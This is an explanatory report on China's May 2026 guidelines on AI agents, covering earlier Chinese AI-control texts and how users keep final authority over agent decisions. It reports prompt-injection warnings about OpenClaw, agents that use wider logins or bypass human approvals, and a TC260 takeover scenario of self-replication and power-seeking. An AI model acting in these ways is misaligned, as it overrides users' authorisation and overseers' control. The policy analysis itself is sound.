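# Human oversight in China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

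## What the guidelines are and why they were issued

The *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见) are China's first national policy document on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for people instead of only answering their questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued them jointly on 8 May 2026. Official English-language reports call them "guidelines", and they are not a law. They cover how agents should spread through the Chinese economy and what control people should keep over them. The central requirement on control is that users know what an agent decides by itself and have the final say over it, and that the agent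 stays within what its user has authorised.

### What counts as an agent

In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the guidelines define agents as "intelligent systems with autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". For example, an agent asked to book a train to Shanghai for Friday might read the timetable and the user's calendar (perception), recall that the user likes to arrive before noon (memory), pick a train (decision-making), exchange data with the railway's booking system (interaction) and buy the ticket (execution). The definition also covers robots, which later items call "embodied agents" and promote for cleaning, warehouse work and disaster rescue.

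A chatbot returns text, and the user decides whether to act on it, for example by buying a ticket. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) likewise distinguishes chat assistants, which answer questions, from agents, which can read files, open browsers and run programs once the user has authorised them. A person therefore always stands between a chatbot's output and its effect on the world, whereas an agent acts without that check unless a developer or user arranges one. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full English translation of the guidelines and a commentary, lists the product questions that follow: whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, email customers or submit government forms.

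DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the Chinese terms for "agent" into two groups. One group uses *dàilǐ* (代理), a representative or proxy who acts on someone's behalf. The other, which includes *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), literally an "intelligent entity", stresses the system's independence. The guidelines use *zhìnéngtǐ*, and their definition does not mention a user. Users appear later, in the provisions on who may decide what.

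Those provisions, and the debate around them, rely on a few ordinary words that are easy to run together:

- A **permission** is access: what the agent's software can technically reach, such as a mailbox, a folder or a payment account.
- An **authorisation** is consent: what the user has allowed the agent to do with that access, and within what limits.
- An **approval** is a yes to one particular action before the agent takes it, for example a payment of a stated sum to a stated seller.
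- **Supervision** takes place while the agent works: a person, or monitoring software, follows its actions and can step in.

An agent's permissions can allow more than its user has authorised, and much of the trouble with agents starts with this gap. An agent with full access to a mailbox can delete every message in it, even if its user only authorised it to sort them. The guidelines use the ideas of permission and authorisation without defining either. Item 6 ties three classes of decision to the permissions each requires and forbids agents to exceed the user's authorisation. Item 8 calls for research on permission management, and item 10 calls for people and machines to work together to review, intercept and block an agent's actions.

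### The three issuing bodies and the shape of the document

The CAC, China's internet regulator, is listed first among the three signatories, and one of its officials explained the guidelines to the press. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to a propaganda office that the government set up in 2011 to manage online content. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information to its responsibilities. It has both a state name and a party name, and it formally sits under the Central Committee of the Communist Party, outside the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaking the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws.

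The other two are ordinary government bodies with economic jobs. The NDRC makes and carries out policy on economic and social development and oversees macroeconomic policy, according to CSIS's *Original Source* profile of the commission. MIIT sets industrial plans, policies and standards and helps safeguard information security, according to CSIS's profile of the ministry. An agent that can pay bills and run factory schedules falls within the remit of all three. That a regulator of content and data signed together with the state's main planners of growth and industry suggests the guidelines are meant to serve economic development as well as regulation.

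The document sets out four principles, followed by 38 numbered items. The principles are safety and controllability (安全可控), orderly development under clear rules, innovation, and development led by practical applications. The first requires agents to be safe, reliable and trustworthy from research through deployment to promotion on the market. Items 1 to 4 cover foundations, namely better models and datasets, development tools, technical standards, and an "intelligent internet" on which agents would have digital identities and could find one another. Items 5 to 14, about a quarter of the total, concern security. Their subjects include decision-making authority, behavioural controls, supply chains, tiered governance (stricter regulation in sensitive sectors and lighter regulation for everyday uses) and self-regulation by industry. Items 15 to 33, half the total, each describe one use that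 the three bodies want to encourage, such as laboratory research, power-grid dispatch, credit-risk checks, medical imaging or the drafting of court documents. Items 34 to 38 concern the surrounding ecosystem, including open-source projects, software stores for agents and help for companies going abroad.

### The reasons the CAC gave

On the day the guidelines were published, an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) explained their background in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official said that agent products were appearing ever faster and were already widely used, giving as examples phone assistants, assistants built into other devices, and agents that run in the cloud. Agents made work and life easier, the official said, but their high autonomy (高自主性) and high permissions (高权限) created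 risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour.

The diagnosis depends on autonomy and wide permissions occurring together. A backup tool has wide permissions but no autonomy, so it does the same thing every night. A system with autonomy and no permissions can do little more than produce bad text. When one product has both, its misreadings can lead to mistaken deletions, messages and payments. The Chinese phrase for the second risk, 越权操作, means operations that overstep one's authority, which is again the gap between permission and authorisation. "Loss of control" (行为失控) is the vaguest of the three risks. In an answer about phone assistants and cloud agents, it most naturally means a single agent behaving in ways its user did not intend or cannot stop, not a machine takeover.

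The Geopolitechs commentary supports that reading, noting that catastrophic risk is not at the centre of the guidelines. It reports that many Chinese experts think American scenarios of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". These experts argue that people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut it down. Their argument is reasonable as long as the caps hold, which is an engineering question. In March 2026, Chinese security officials had reported that such caps might not hold on one very popular agent.

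Besides risk, the official gave another reason for the guidelines, which explains why there was a policy on agents at all. The official called them a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), an August 2025 plan for bringing AI into nearly every part of the economy. The plan calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target makes it clear to officials that they are expected to promote adoption, but the sentence that sets it gives no denominator, so it is unclear whether 70% refers to people, households, firms or devices.

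Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at the firm Shihui Partners, reads the guidelines mainly in this way. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that Wang treats 2026 as the intermediate year in which the government must push the 70% target forward. Wang also sees the text as addressed to governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies, which now have rules for pilots, testing and wider rollout. On this view, a cautious hospital or state bank needed written confirmation that agents were allowed, and on what terms. The view fits the 19 scenarios well, but it fits item 6, on the authority of individual users, less well, because such institutions did not need that item to start a pilot.

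### OpenClaw in early 2026

Events in China two months earlier help explain that part of the guidelines. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) explains that OpenClaw is a "harness" around an AI model rather than a model itself. The user chooses a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to tools such as email, calendars and messaging apps, and a memory of what the agent has done. It runs on the user's own machine and can answer emails or make reservations without further prompting.

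The agent became a craze in March 2026. Nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday afternoon to have engineers install it, and other engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) for a home visit. Users called this "raising a lobster", after the red lobster in the logo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* cites a mid-March count by the security firm SecurityScorecard of 85,000 active instances in China and 48,900 in the United States. Xiaomi began limited testing of an agent for its smartphones on 6 March, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), and Honor and Huawei announced products of their own within days. Liao and Chen report that local governments also offered support, including computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) from a development zone in Hefei and similar help in Shenzhen,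 Wuxi and Changshu.

Official warnings came in the same weeks. Liao and Chen describe a risk alert that the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, issued on 10 March. Attackers could hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page might then give away the keys to its user's system. An agent might also misunderstand its user and delete important emails. Some add-ons for OpenClaw stole passwords. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports a further official alert that permission controls could fail in the middle of a task, and that the agent might then take unauthorised actions or ignore its user's instructions. The three risks that the CAC named in May all appear in these two alerts.

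Government offices and state companies reacted more bluntly. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices were outright bans, while others only required staff to get approval before using it. Besides the technical worries, the report raises a political one, that the Party might lose control over a powerful new technology, as it had once feared with the big internet companies. This is a third meaning of "loss of control", and it has little to do with whether a user can stop an agent.

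CNCERT and an industry association published safety advice for the general public on 22 March. They advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, not to give it administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data away from it. These restrictions on permissions limit what an agent can reach. They do not cover which decisions the agent should hand back to its user once it has the access it needs, a question the May guidelines took up.

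It is hard to say how far OpenClaw caused the guidelines. The CAC official did not name it. The State Council set its target half a year before the craze, and Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* notes that the premier's annual work report first mentioned intelligent agents in March 2026, so the push to deploy them did not depend on OpenClaw. But the risks named in May overlap closely with those in the March alerts. State media also associated OpenClaw with the guidelines. The copy of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) on the government's Belt and Road website carries a photograph of a phone running OpenClaw. Most likely, the government issued the guidelines because of its drive to adopt agents, and OpenClaw made the provisions on control more pressing.

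### Deployment and control together

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the guidelines' approach a "familiar dual-track playbook", in which the authorities speed up development and tighten security at the same time. Geopolitechs summarizes the order of priority as "deploy first, govern along the way". The CAC official said that development and security reinforce each other.

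The events of March provide some evidence for that. The banks that barred OpenClaw were the kind of large institution the adoption plan depends on, and they barred it because it was unsafe. A better-controlled agent would presumably have met less resistance. But the two aims also conflict within the product. Approval requests use up some of the time an agent is supposed to save, and when a user withholds a permission, there are tasks the agent can't do. Item 22 of the guidelines promotes agents for online shopping, navigation and bill payment, and calls for them to work better across different apps and devices. An agent can do that only with the high permissions that the CAC named as a source of risk.

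## 2019 to April 2026: how human control entered Chinese AI policy

In June 2019, a state expert committee listed safety and controllability (安全可控) as one of eight principles for responsible AI. The three authorities used the same four characters for the first principle of the May 2026 guidelines. In between, Chinese officials and experts wrote several more texts on human control of AI, which differ on who should hold that control and what it should cover. Until 2026, all of the texts were guidance or political direction with no penalties attached.

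### Two meanings of "controllable"

Chinese technology policy uses the word 可控 ("controllable") in two senses. It can mean that people can direct an AI system, check what it does and stop it. It can also mean that China can build and maintain a technology without depending on foreign suppliers, usually in the phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). An agent that deletes files without asking can still be controllable in the second sense if it is built entirely on Chinese chips and software.

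The two senses often appear close together. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) discusses how the state should protect people from the social and ethical risks of AI, including unsafe algorithms and unclear responsibility. This subject is close to the first sense, but the article belongs to a journal series whose title uses the second, on the "safety" and "independent and controllable" development of AI. An English translation that uses only the word "controllable" hides the difference.

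### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (2019) published its eight principles on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates the fifth as "secure/safe and controllable", because 安全 can mean both safety and security. In the Chinese text, the committee says AI systems should keep becoming more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and should "gradually" become possible to audit, supervise and trace. This first sense of "controllable" describes qualities of the machines, and the committee did not specify who would supervise them.

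The principles also do not give anyone a right to refuse or stop an AI system. The fourth mentions an individual's right to know and right to choose, but only in connection with privacy and personal data. The sixth says people have a right to know when AI is used and should be told of its possible risks. The eighth calls for continued research into the risks of future, more advanced AI. All eight are principles that the parties involved in AI development "should" follow, with no regulator to enforce them.

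On 25 September 2021 the same committee went much further, in a set of ethical norms covering the management, development, supply and use of AI. The relevant passage is the fourth of six basic requirements in Article 3. In the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), humans have "fully autonomous decision-making rights", and three more specific rights follow:

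- to accept or reject a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- to terminate the operation of an AI system at any time.

The passage ends with a demand that AI be "always under human control". "Control" again has its first sense, but here it is something people have as well as a property of the system.

These rights are broad, and it is hard to tell who holds them because the text gives them to "humans" in general. Read literally, the norms would let a loan applicant shut down a bank's credit model, which the committee is very unlikely to have intended. A more natural reading is that customers may refuse or leave a service and the operator may switch the system off, but the norms do not make that distinction. Nobody had to settle the matter because, as CSET points out, the document specifies neither enforcement nor punishments. The science ministry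 described the norms as "ethical guidance" (伦理指引) in its notice *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021).

The three rights are also all-or-nothing. A person can take the service or refuse it, and can let the system run or stop it. That works well for a chatbot or a recommendation feed, but less well for an agent that plans a trip, because most users would want the agent to compare flights by itself and ask before buying one. The norms have no provision for letting a system take some steps by itself while requiring approval for others.

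### The 2024 framework and the takeover scenario

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released the next text, an AI safety framework, on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC arranged the release during its annual cybersecurity week and keeps its influence over AI policy partly through the committee's yearly updates.

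TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) mentions loss of control only in its catalogue of risks. Its four principles concern cautious support for innovation, quick responses to new risks, the combination of technical and management measures, and international cooperation. The catalogue describes two kinds of loss of control. In the first, an AI system used in finance, energy or traffic might fail or escape its operators' control after misuse or an attack, and endanger people and property. In the second, a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans".

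TC260 listed the takeover scenario under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in attitudes to work, childbearing and education. A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. It gives only one for this scenario, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help a power company with a faulty system, but it is much less clear that they would stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

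The framework gives more practical guidance on everyday control, but mainly to institutions. It says users in key sectors should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". They should avoid relying entirely on AI for decisions, record cases where staff overrule it, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The separate advice to ordinary users includes none of these measures. It tells them to choose reputable providers, read the terms of service, protect their personal information and guard against addiction among minors.

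Service providers' one related task was to support users' "supervision and control" in consent forms and service agreements. TC260 describes users' part in controlling the system as a responsibility they take on by contract, whereas the 2021 norms had described it as a right.

Throughout, control means human command over AI. TC260 treated dependence on foreign technology separately, as a supply-chain risk, because other countries might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. To address that risk, it proposed more varied suppliers and joint development of chips and software.

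### The Politburo session of April 2025

Both senses of "controllable" came up when the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official account, Xi Jinping called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). To that end, he wanted better laws and ethical rules, along with systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He also urged a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so that China would have an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) foundation of AI hardware and software.

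Ministries learn what the leadership wants from them through speeches at study sessions, although these speeches are not law. This one treated control as a task for the state, and neither demand concerned what an individual user may decide. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still calls for the same systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response in its principle on loss of control.

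### The 2025 framework and the new principle

TC260 released the second version of its framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it kept the same overall structure and added detail to each part (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, 2025). The changes on loss of control were larger than this summary suggests.

The takeover scenario also became more specific. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the new version added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before gathering resources, replicating and seeking power. The scenario had been one entry in a long list of risks in 2024, but a year later TC260 made preventing it part of a governance principle for the whole framework, "trusted application,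 preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

The remedies also became more concrete. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in extreme situations. It also quotes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that puts loss of control first. The appendix calls for a human control system at "critical stages" of AI systems, so that humans retain "the final decision-making authority".

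This sentence is the closest forerunner of the May 2026 rule that users have the final say over an agent's decisions. But it gives authority to "humans", who could be the developer's engineers, a company's managers or the person using the product. That authority applies at critical stages, which the sentence does not define.

The appendix also covers problems of very different sizes. Circuit breakers are for emergencies, whereas final authority at critical stages could be part of ordinary work, such as a doctor signing a treatment plan. The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控, is broad enough to include both. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It separates two elements of the general meaning, neither of which requires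 power-seeking by a machine: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, and people lose the ability to manage it.

Experts close to the policy process considered the change important. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer cite, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Wang's commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, which had guided the framework, so it is weak evidence of how much the principle would change practice.

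Version 2.0 is not binding, however, and it does not make clear which of its nearly thirty risks matter most to the leadership. Sheehan and Singer note that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. They also connect the new concern with the Party's own control, a worry that returned with OpenClaw in 2026.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, although TC260 published an official English translation and presented the first version as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. By then, the first version had already led to domestic standards. In January 2025, four months after its release, the committee drafted a plan for the standards needed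 to implement it, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The committee's voluntary frameworks are therefore a reasonable guide to later requirements, although the requirements may take time to follow and cover only part of a framework.

### The ethics review measures of spring 2026

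The first of these texts backed by penalties was the *Measures for the Ethical Review and Services of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology (Trial)*. Ten government departments, led by MIIT, issued the final version, dated 20 March 2026, according to the Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute of Physics in Beijing. They made it public at the start of April, and it took effect on issue. Article 32 provides for investigations and penalties under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "trial guideline". The measures set no fines of their own, so a penalty presumably depends on what those laws allow.

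They apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health. Universities, companies and other bodies that do such work must have an ethics committee, and they can use an outside service centre if their own committee is not able to do the review. Reviewers consider six subjects, including whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. They must ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation of models and systems", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). This is control in the first sense, but it is held by users rather than by the frameworks' "humans". Reviewers also check for plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

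Some work needs a second review by outside experts. An annex lists three kinds, and one of them is the development of highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health. Software that adjusts a patient's medication without waiting for a nurse would probably qualify. Its developer would go through these steps:

1. The project leader submits a plan that covers the algorithms, data, testing and intended users, together with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written commitment to follow the ethical rules.
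2. At least five committee members meet to review it. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, with more time for complex cases.
3. If the project passes, the developer applies for the expert review. A provincial authority or the responsible ministry assembles a panel, which checks within 30 days whether the first opinion was reasonable and followed the rules.
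4. The original committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
5. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least every six months instead of every twelve, and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

The developer must also register the project on a national platform and report on it every year. Geopolitechs compares this arrangement to the continuing oversight of medicines and calls it a "quasi-administrative approval process". The comparison is fair for the expert stage, but a committee inside the organisation that wants to build the system normally makes the first and last decisions. This committee must work independently, though how effective that requirement is depends on enforcement.

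Developers may skip the expert review if their work already falls under registration, filing or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's official explanation, presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

The provision on user control changed little from the August 2025 draft, but some of the text around it became weaker. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as of intended use, while the final text mentions only the expected application. The draft also required records good enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong. The final version still requires logs and traceability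 but no longer states that purpose.

The measures do not define "highly autonomous" or "basic operation", so it is unclear which AI agents need the expert review. A medical or industrial agent could well need it, but a shopping assistant is harder to classify, since its mistakes usually cost money rather than harm health. The review is also tied to a development project. It can establish that a user is able to intervene, but not when the agent has to stop and ask.

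### What was missing in April 2026

By then, Chinese regulators had written many binding rules for particular kinds of AI service, and a few gave people some control. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's overview from the end of April, describes the regulatory system as largely in place. It starts with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which require providers to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Geopolitechs reports that ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms must build in a human override to protect workers from exploitation by algorithms.

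The common theme of the newest rules was the effect of human-like AI on people's emotions, behaviour and safety, not the delegation of tasks to AI. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews what regulators issued in a few weeks of early 2026. It covers the ethics measures, rules for AI companions that imitate human personalities, a draft on digital humans and a set of standards for humanoid robots.

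No national text before May 2026 appears to have set out how to divide decisions between a user and an agent. For example, an agent with access to its user's bank account might receive an electricity bill for twice the usual amount. Under the 2021 norms, the user could switch the agent off. The 2025 framework would keep a human in charge at critical stages, and the ethics measures would have reviewers ask whether the user could intervene. None of these documents specifies whether the agent may pay the bill without asking.

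## May 2026: which decisions belong to the user

Item 6 of the guidelines, "Clarifying Decision-Making Authority", is two sentences long in English translation. It divides decisions into three classes, gives users two rights over decisions an agent makes by itself, and forbids agents to go beyond what the user has authorised. It lists no specific actions, so it does not settle the case of the unusually high electricity bill.

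### The wording

The item first requires any division of decisions to comply with laws, regulations, social morality and ethical norms. Users therefore can't make an unlawful act acceptable by authorising it, for example by telling an agent to buy up concert tickets under false names.

The three classes follow. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the task is to define "the boundaries and required permissions" for each of them:

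- **User-only decisions** are those "reserved exclusively for users". The agent may still carry out the user's choice, but it may not make the choice.
- **Authorised decisions** are those the agent may make once the user has given permission.
- **Autonomous decisions** are those the agent makes by itself.

Users keep the right to know about autonomous decisions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. These rights make most sense for autonomous decisions, because users make user-only decisions themselves and an agent must get permission before making an authorised one. The guidelines do not specify when the user must learn of an autonomous decision or in how much detail. A message before each step would satisfy the right to know, but a log that the user can open a week later might also satisfy it.

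The last clause, which bans exceeding the user's authorisation, applies to all three classes. An agent that may choose a hotel by itself still may not book one in the wrong city. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) gives a more serious example, from a list of ten risks that the China Academy of Industrial Internet published in November. An agent without the access it needs for a task finds a login with wider access and continues without asking its user, so there is no record of approval.

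Translations differ on whether the list of classes is complete. The Geopolitechs version reads like a complete list. In the lawyer Maggie Meng's version, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, the item calls for "reasonable boundaries among various decision-making methods, such as" the three classes, which makes them examples. Under that wording, regulators could add a fourth class, perhaps for decisions that need a second person's approval, without contradicting the item.

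The translations also switch between decisions and actions. In Geopolitechs's translation, users keep authority over "autonomous agent actions", although the classes are of decisions. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives the final clause in Chinese as 智能体执行操作不得超出用户授权范围 (the operations an agent carries out must not exceed the scope of the user's authorisation). Under this wording, an agent that only drafts a plan for an unauthorised purchase has not broken the rule.

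The term "human oversight" comes from the commentary that accompanies the Geopolitechs translation of the guidelines and does not appear in the translation itself. The commentary also compares the division of decisions with European debates about "meaningful human control". The nearest phrase in the translated text is in item 10, on people and machines working together to review, intercept and block what agents do. "Human oversight" is a fair summary of the document as a whole, but it fits item 6 less well, because oversight suggests that somebody watches the agent, whereas item 6 is about who decides. Item 6 also gives its rights to "users", a narrower group than humans in general.

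### A phone agent books a trip

虎嗅网 gives the example of a person who tells a phone agent to book a flight to Shanghai next week on a budget of 5,000 yuan. The agent has to find a flight, confirm identity details and pay, and it may later have to change the booking or ask for a refund.

The table shows one way to sort four such steps. It is only an illustration, since item 6 assigns no action to any class.

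| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching fares | Autonomous | The search costs nothing and commits the user to nothing. |
| Entering identity data | Authorised | The agent hands personal details to another company, which the user may want to choose. |
| Paying for the ticket | Authorised | The agent spends the user's money, so the user sets the amount and the seller. |
| Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | User-only | The user loses the ticket and the fare, and no later instruction to the agent brings them back. |

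Other people would sort these steps differently. A business traveller might let the agent pay for any ticket under 2,000 yuan without asking. A fare search can also be more sensitive than it looks, because searching from the user's account shows the booking company where the user wants to go.

An action's name is also a poor guide to its class. Cancelling a fully refundable ticket an hour after buying it does little harm, but the agent may press the same button to cancel a non-refundable one. If all cancellations were classed the same way, the agent would either interrupt the user over trivial ones or cancel expensive, non-refundable tickets without asking.

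Agents can also take a harmful step while pursuing a reasonable goal. Meng warns that an agent may carry out its goal "too faithfully", giving the example of an office agent that bypasses human approvals because its task is to improve efficiency. In the trip example, suppose the user asks for an earlier flight, meaning only to see what is available. The agent takes this as a request to switch, finds a good departure and cancels the existing ticket to make room in the budget. If only the user can decide to cancel, the agent has to stop before that step, however it understood the request.

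The user's authorisation may not be enough to complete the booking, because other companies are involved. People's Daily Online reports that a November 2026 notice from MIIT has app developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may call their apps. On devices sold with an agent installed, the agent may not call apps whose developers have not agreed. A month earlier, Yicai's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) had argued for the opposite approach, on the grounds that if users may lawfully press a button themselves, it is odd for the same press to become unlawful when they ask an agent to do it. Item 6 covers only the relationship between user and agent, so it does not settle this dispute.

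### Approval before the act or reversal after it

Item 6 does not specify when users exercise their final say over autonomous decisions. It could mean that users approve each decision before the agent acts, or that they can reverse it afterwards.

Requiring approval before every decision gives the user more control, but this reading fits the text badly. If the agent always needed approval first, its autonomous decisions would be the same as authorised ones, and the guidelines would not need separate classes. CBINEWS's *当智能体自主行动，责任该由谁承担？* (2026), a Chinese computer trade press article, argues that people in companies should set the limits within which an agent decides, because human approval before every action would destroy most of the value of autonomy.

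Reading the final say as a power to reverse the agent's decisions keeps the classes of decisions distinct. It also explains why the final say appears alongside the right to know, since users can only undo what they know about. This reading works well for much of the trip. The user can change an aisle seat the agent chose or move a flight it put in the wrong calendar. A refundable ticket is also reversible, though perhaps for a fee and only until a deadline. The user has to learn of the purchase before then, so a weekly summary would not be enough.

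Overruling the agent does not reverse its cancellation of the non-refundable ticket. Once the ticket is cancelled, the airline can sell the seat to somebody else, and the user's decision does not oblige it to restore the booking. At best, the user can buy the seat again at that day's price.

Sharing identity data is also hard to undo, though less obviously so. The user can ask a booking company to delete a passport number, but the company has already seen it and may have passed it on. An email to a customer or a payment to a fraudster is just as hard to take back. In all these cases, if users get the final say only after the agent has acted, they have little more than the right to be told what happened.

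The most workable interpretation combines the two readings by requiring the user's approval before acts the user can't undo and letting the user reverse the rest. The three authorities did not write a rule for sorting decisions this way, but one can be inferred from the purpose of the final say. Before letting an agent make a decision by itself, a developer should ask whether the user could restore the earlier situation, by when, and how much money or effort that would take. If the user could not restore it, the agent should not make that decision by itself.

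A delay can sometimes replace an approval. 虎嗅网 describes control software that makes high-risk actions wait either for a person's confirmation or for a set period. The travel agent might say at noon that it will change the flight at six unless the user objects. The user doesn't have to reply, but the agent will treat silence as consent even if the user is on a plane all afternoon and doesn't see the message.

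Checking each step separately is not enough either. Meng notes that a small error can grow as an agent works through a long chain of tasks. If the agent gets the date of the flight wrong, it may reserve a hotel, book a train and move two meetings to match. The user could easily reverse any one of these steps, but might not manage to reverse them all before the trip.

### Five levels of autonomy compared

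*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a more detailed scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Developers choose this level, which does not follow automatically from an agent's abilities. They can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task.

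The essay names its five levels after the role that the user plays. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent in item 6.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Nearest class in item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | User-only |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | User-only for the tasks the user keeps, authorised for the others |
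| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan, and can pause it and ask for changes | Mostly autonomous, with a strong final say |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Authorised for those actions, autonomous for the rest |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off in an emergency | Autonomous, with almost no final say |

The match is rough because the levels describe how an agent works as a whole, whereas item 6 sorts individual decisions. The travel agent is closest to level 4. Its user can state in advance which actions need approval, and it then works alone until it reaches one of them. But the user has to decide whether to cancel the ticket, as an operator would, so the same agent can work at different levels during one task.

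Level 5 is hard to reconcile with item 6. The logs give an observer a right to know of sorts, but the observer can't instruct the agent or change its course. The only control is an off-switch that stops everything, so a traveller who disliked the choice of seat would have to abandon the whole booking. If the user's final say is taken seriously, it appears to rule out level 5 for agents that act in the outside world on a user's behalf. The essay suggests that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and that they are easier to justify in closed test environments, where their actions have no outside effects.

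At level 4, the essay raises the question of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. The same problem affects all three classes in item 6, because the agent has to classify each step as it works. On an airline's website, a button marked "change flight" might cancel the original ticket at once. An agent with perfect instructions about cancellations would still fail if it did not recognise that clicking the button was a cancellation. The essay also warns that users who have lost interest may approve whatever they are shown.

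### Who sorts the decisions

Item 6 does not name anyone to draw the boundaries. Item 11, by contrast, makes the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators responsible for deciding where agents may operate in sensitive sectors. In the press Q&A that Geopolitechs also translates, the CAC official said that work on permission management and behavioural control should guide product research and development. This suggests that developers will draw most of the boundaries, at least at first.

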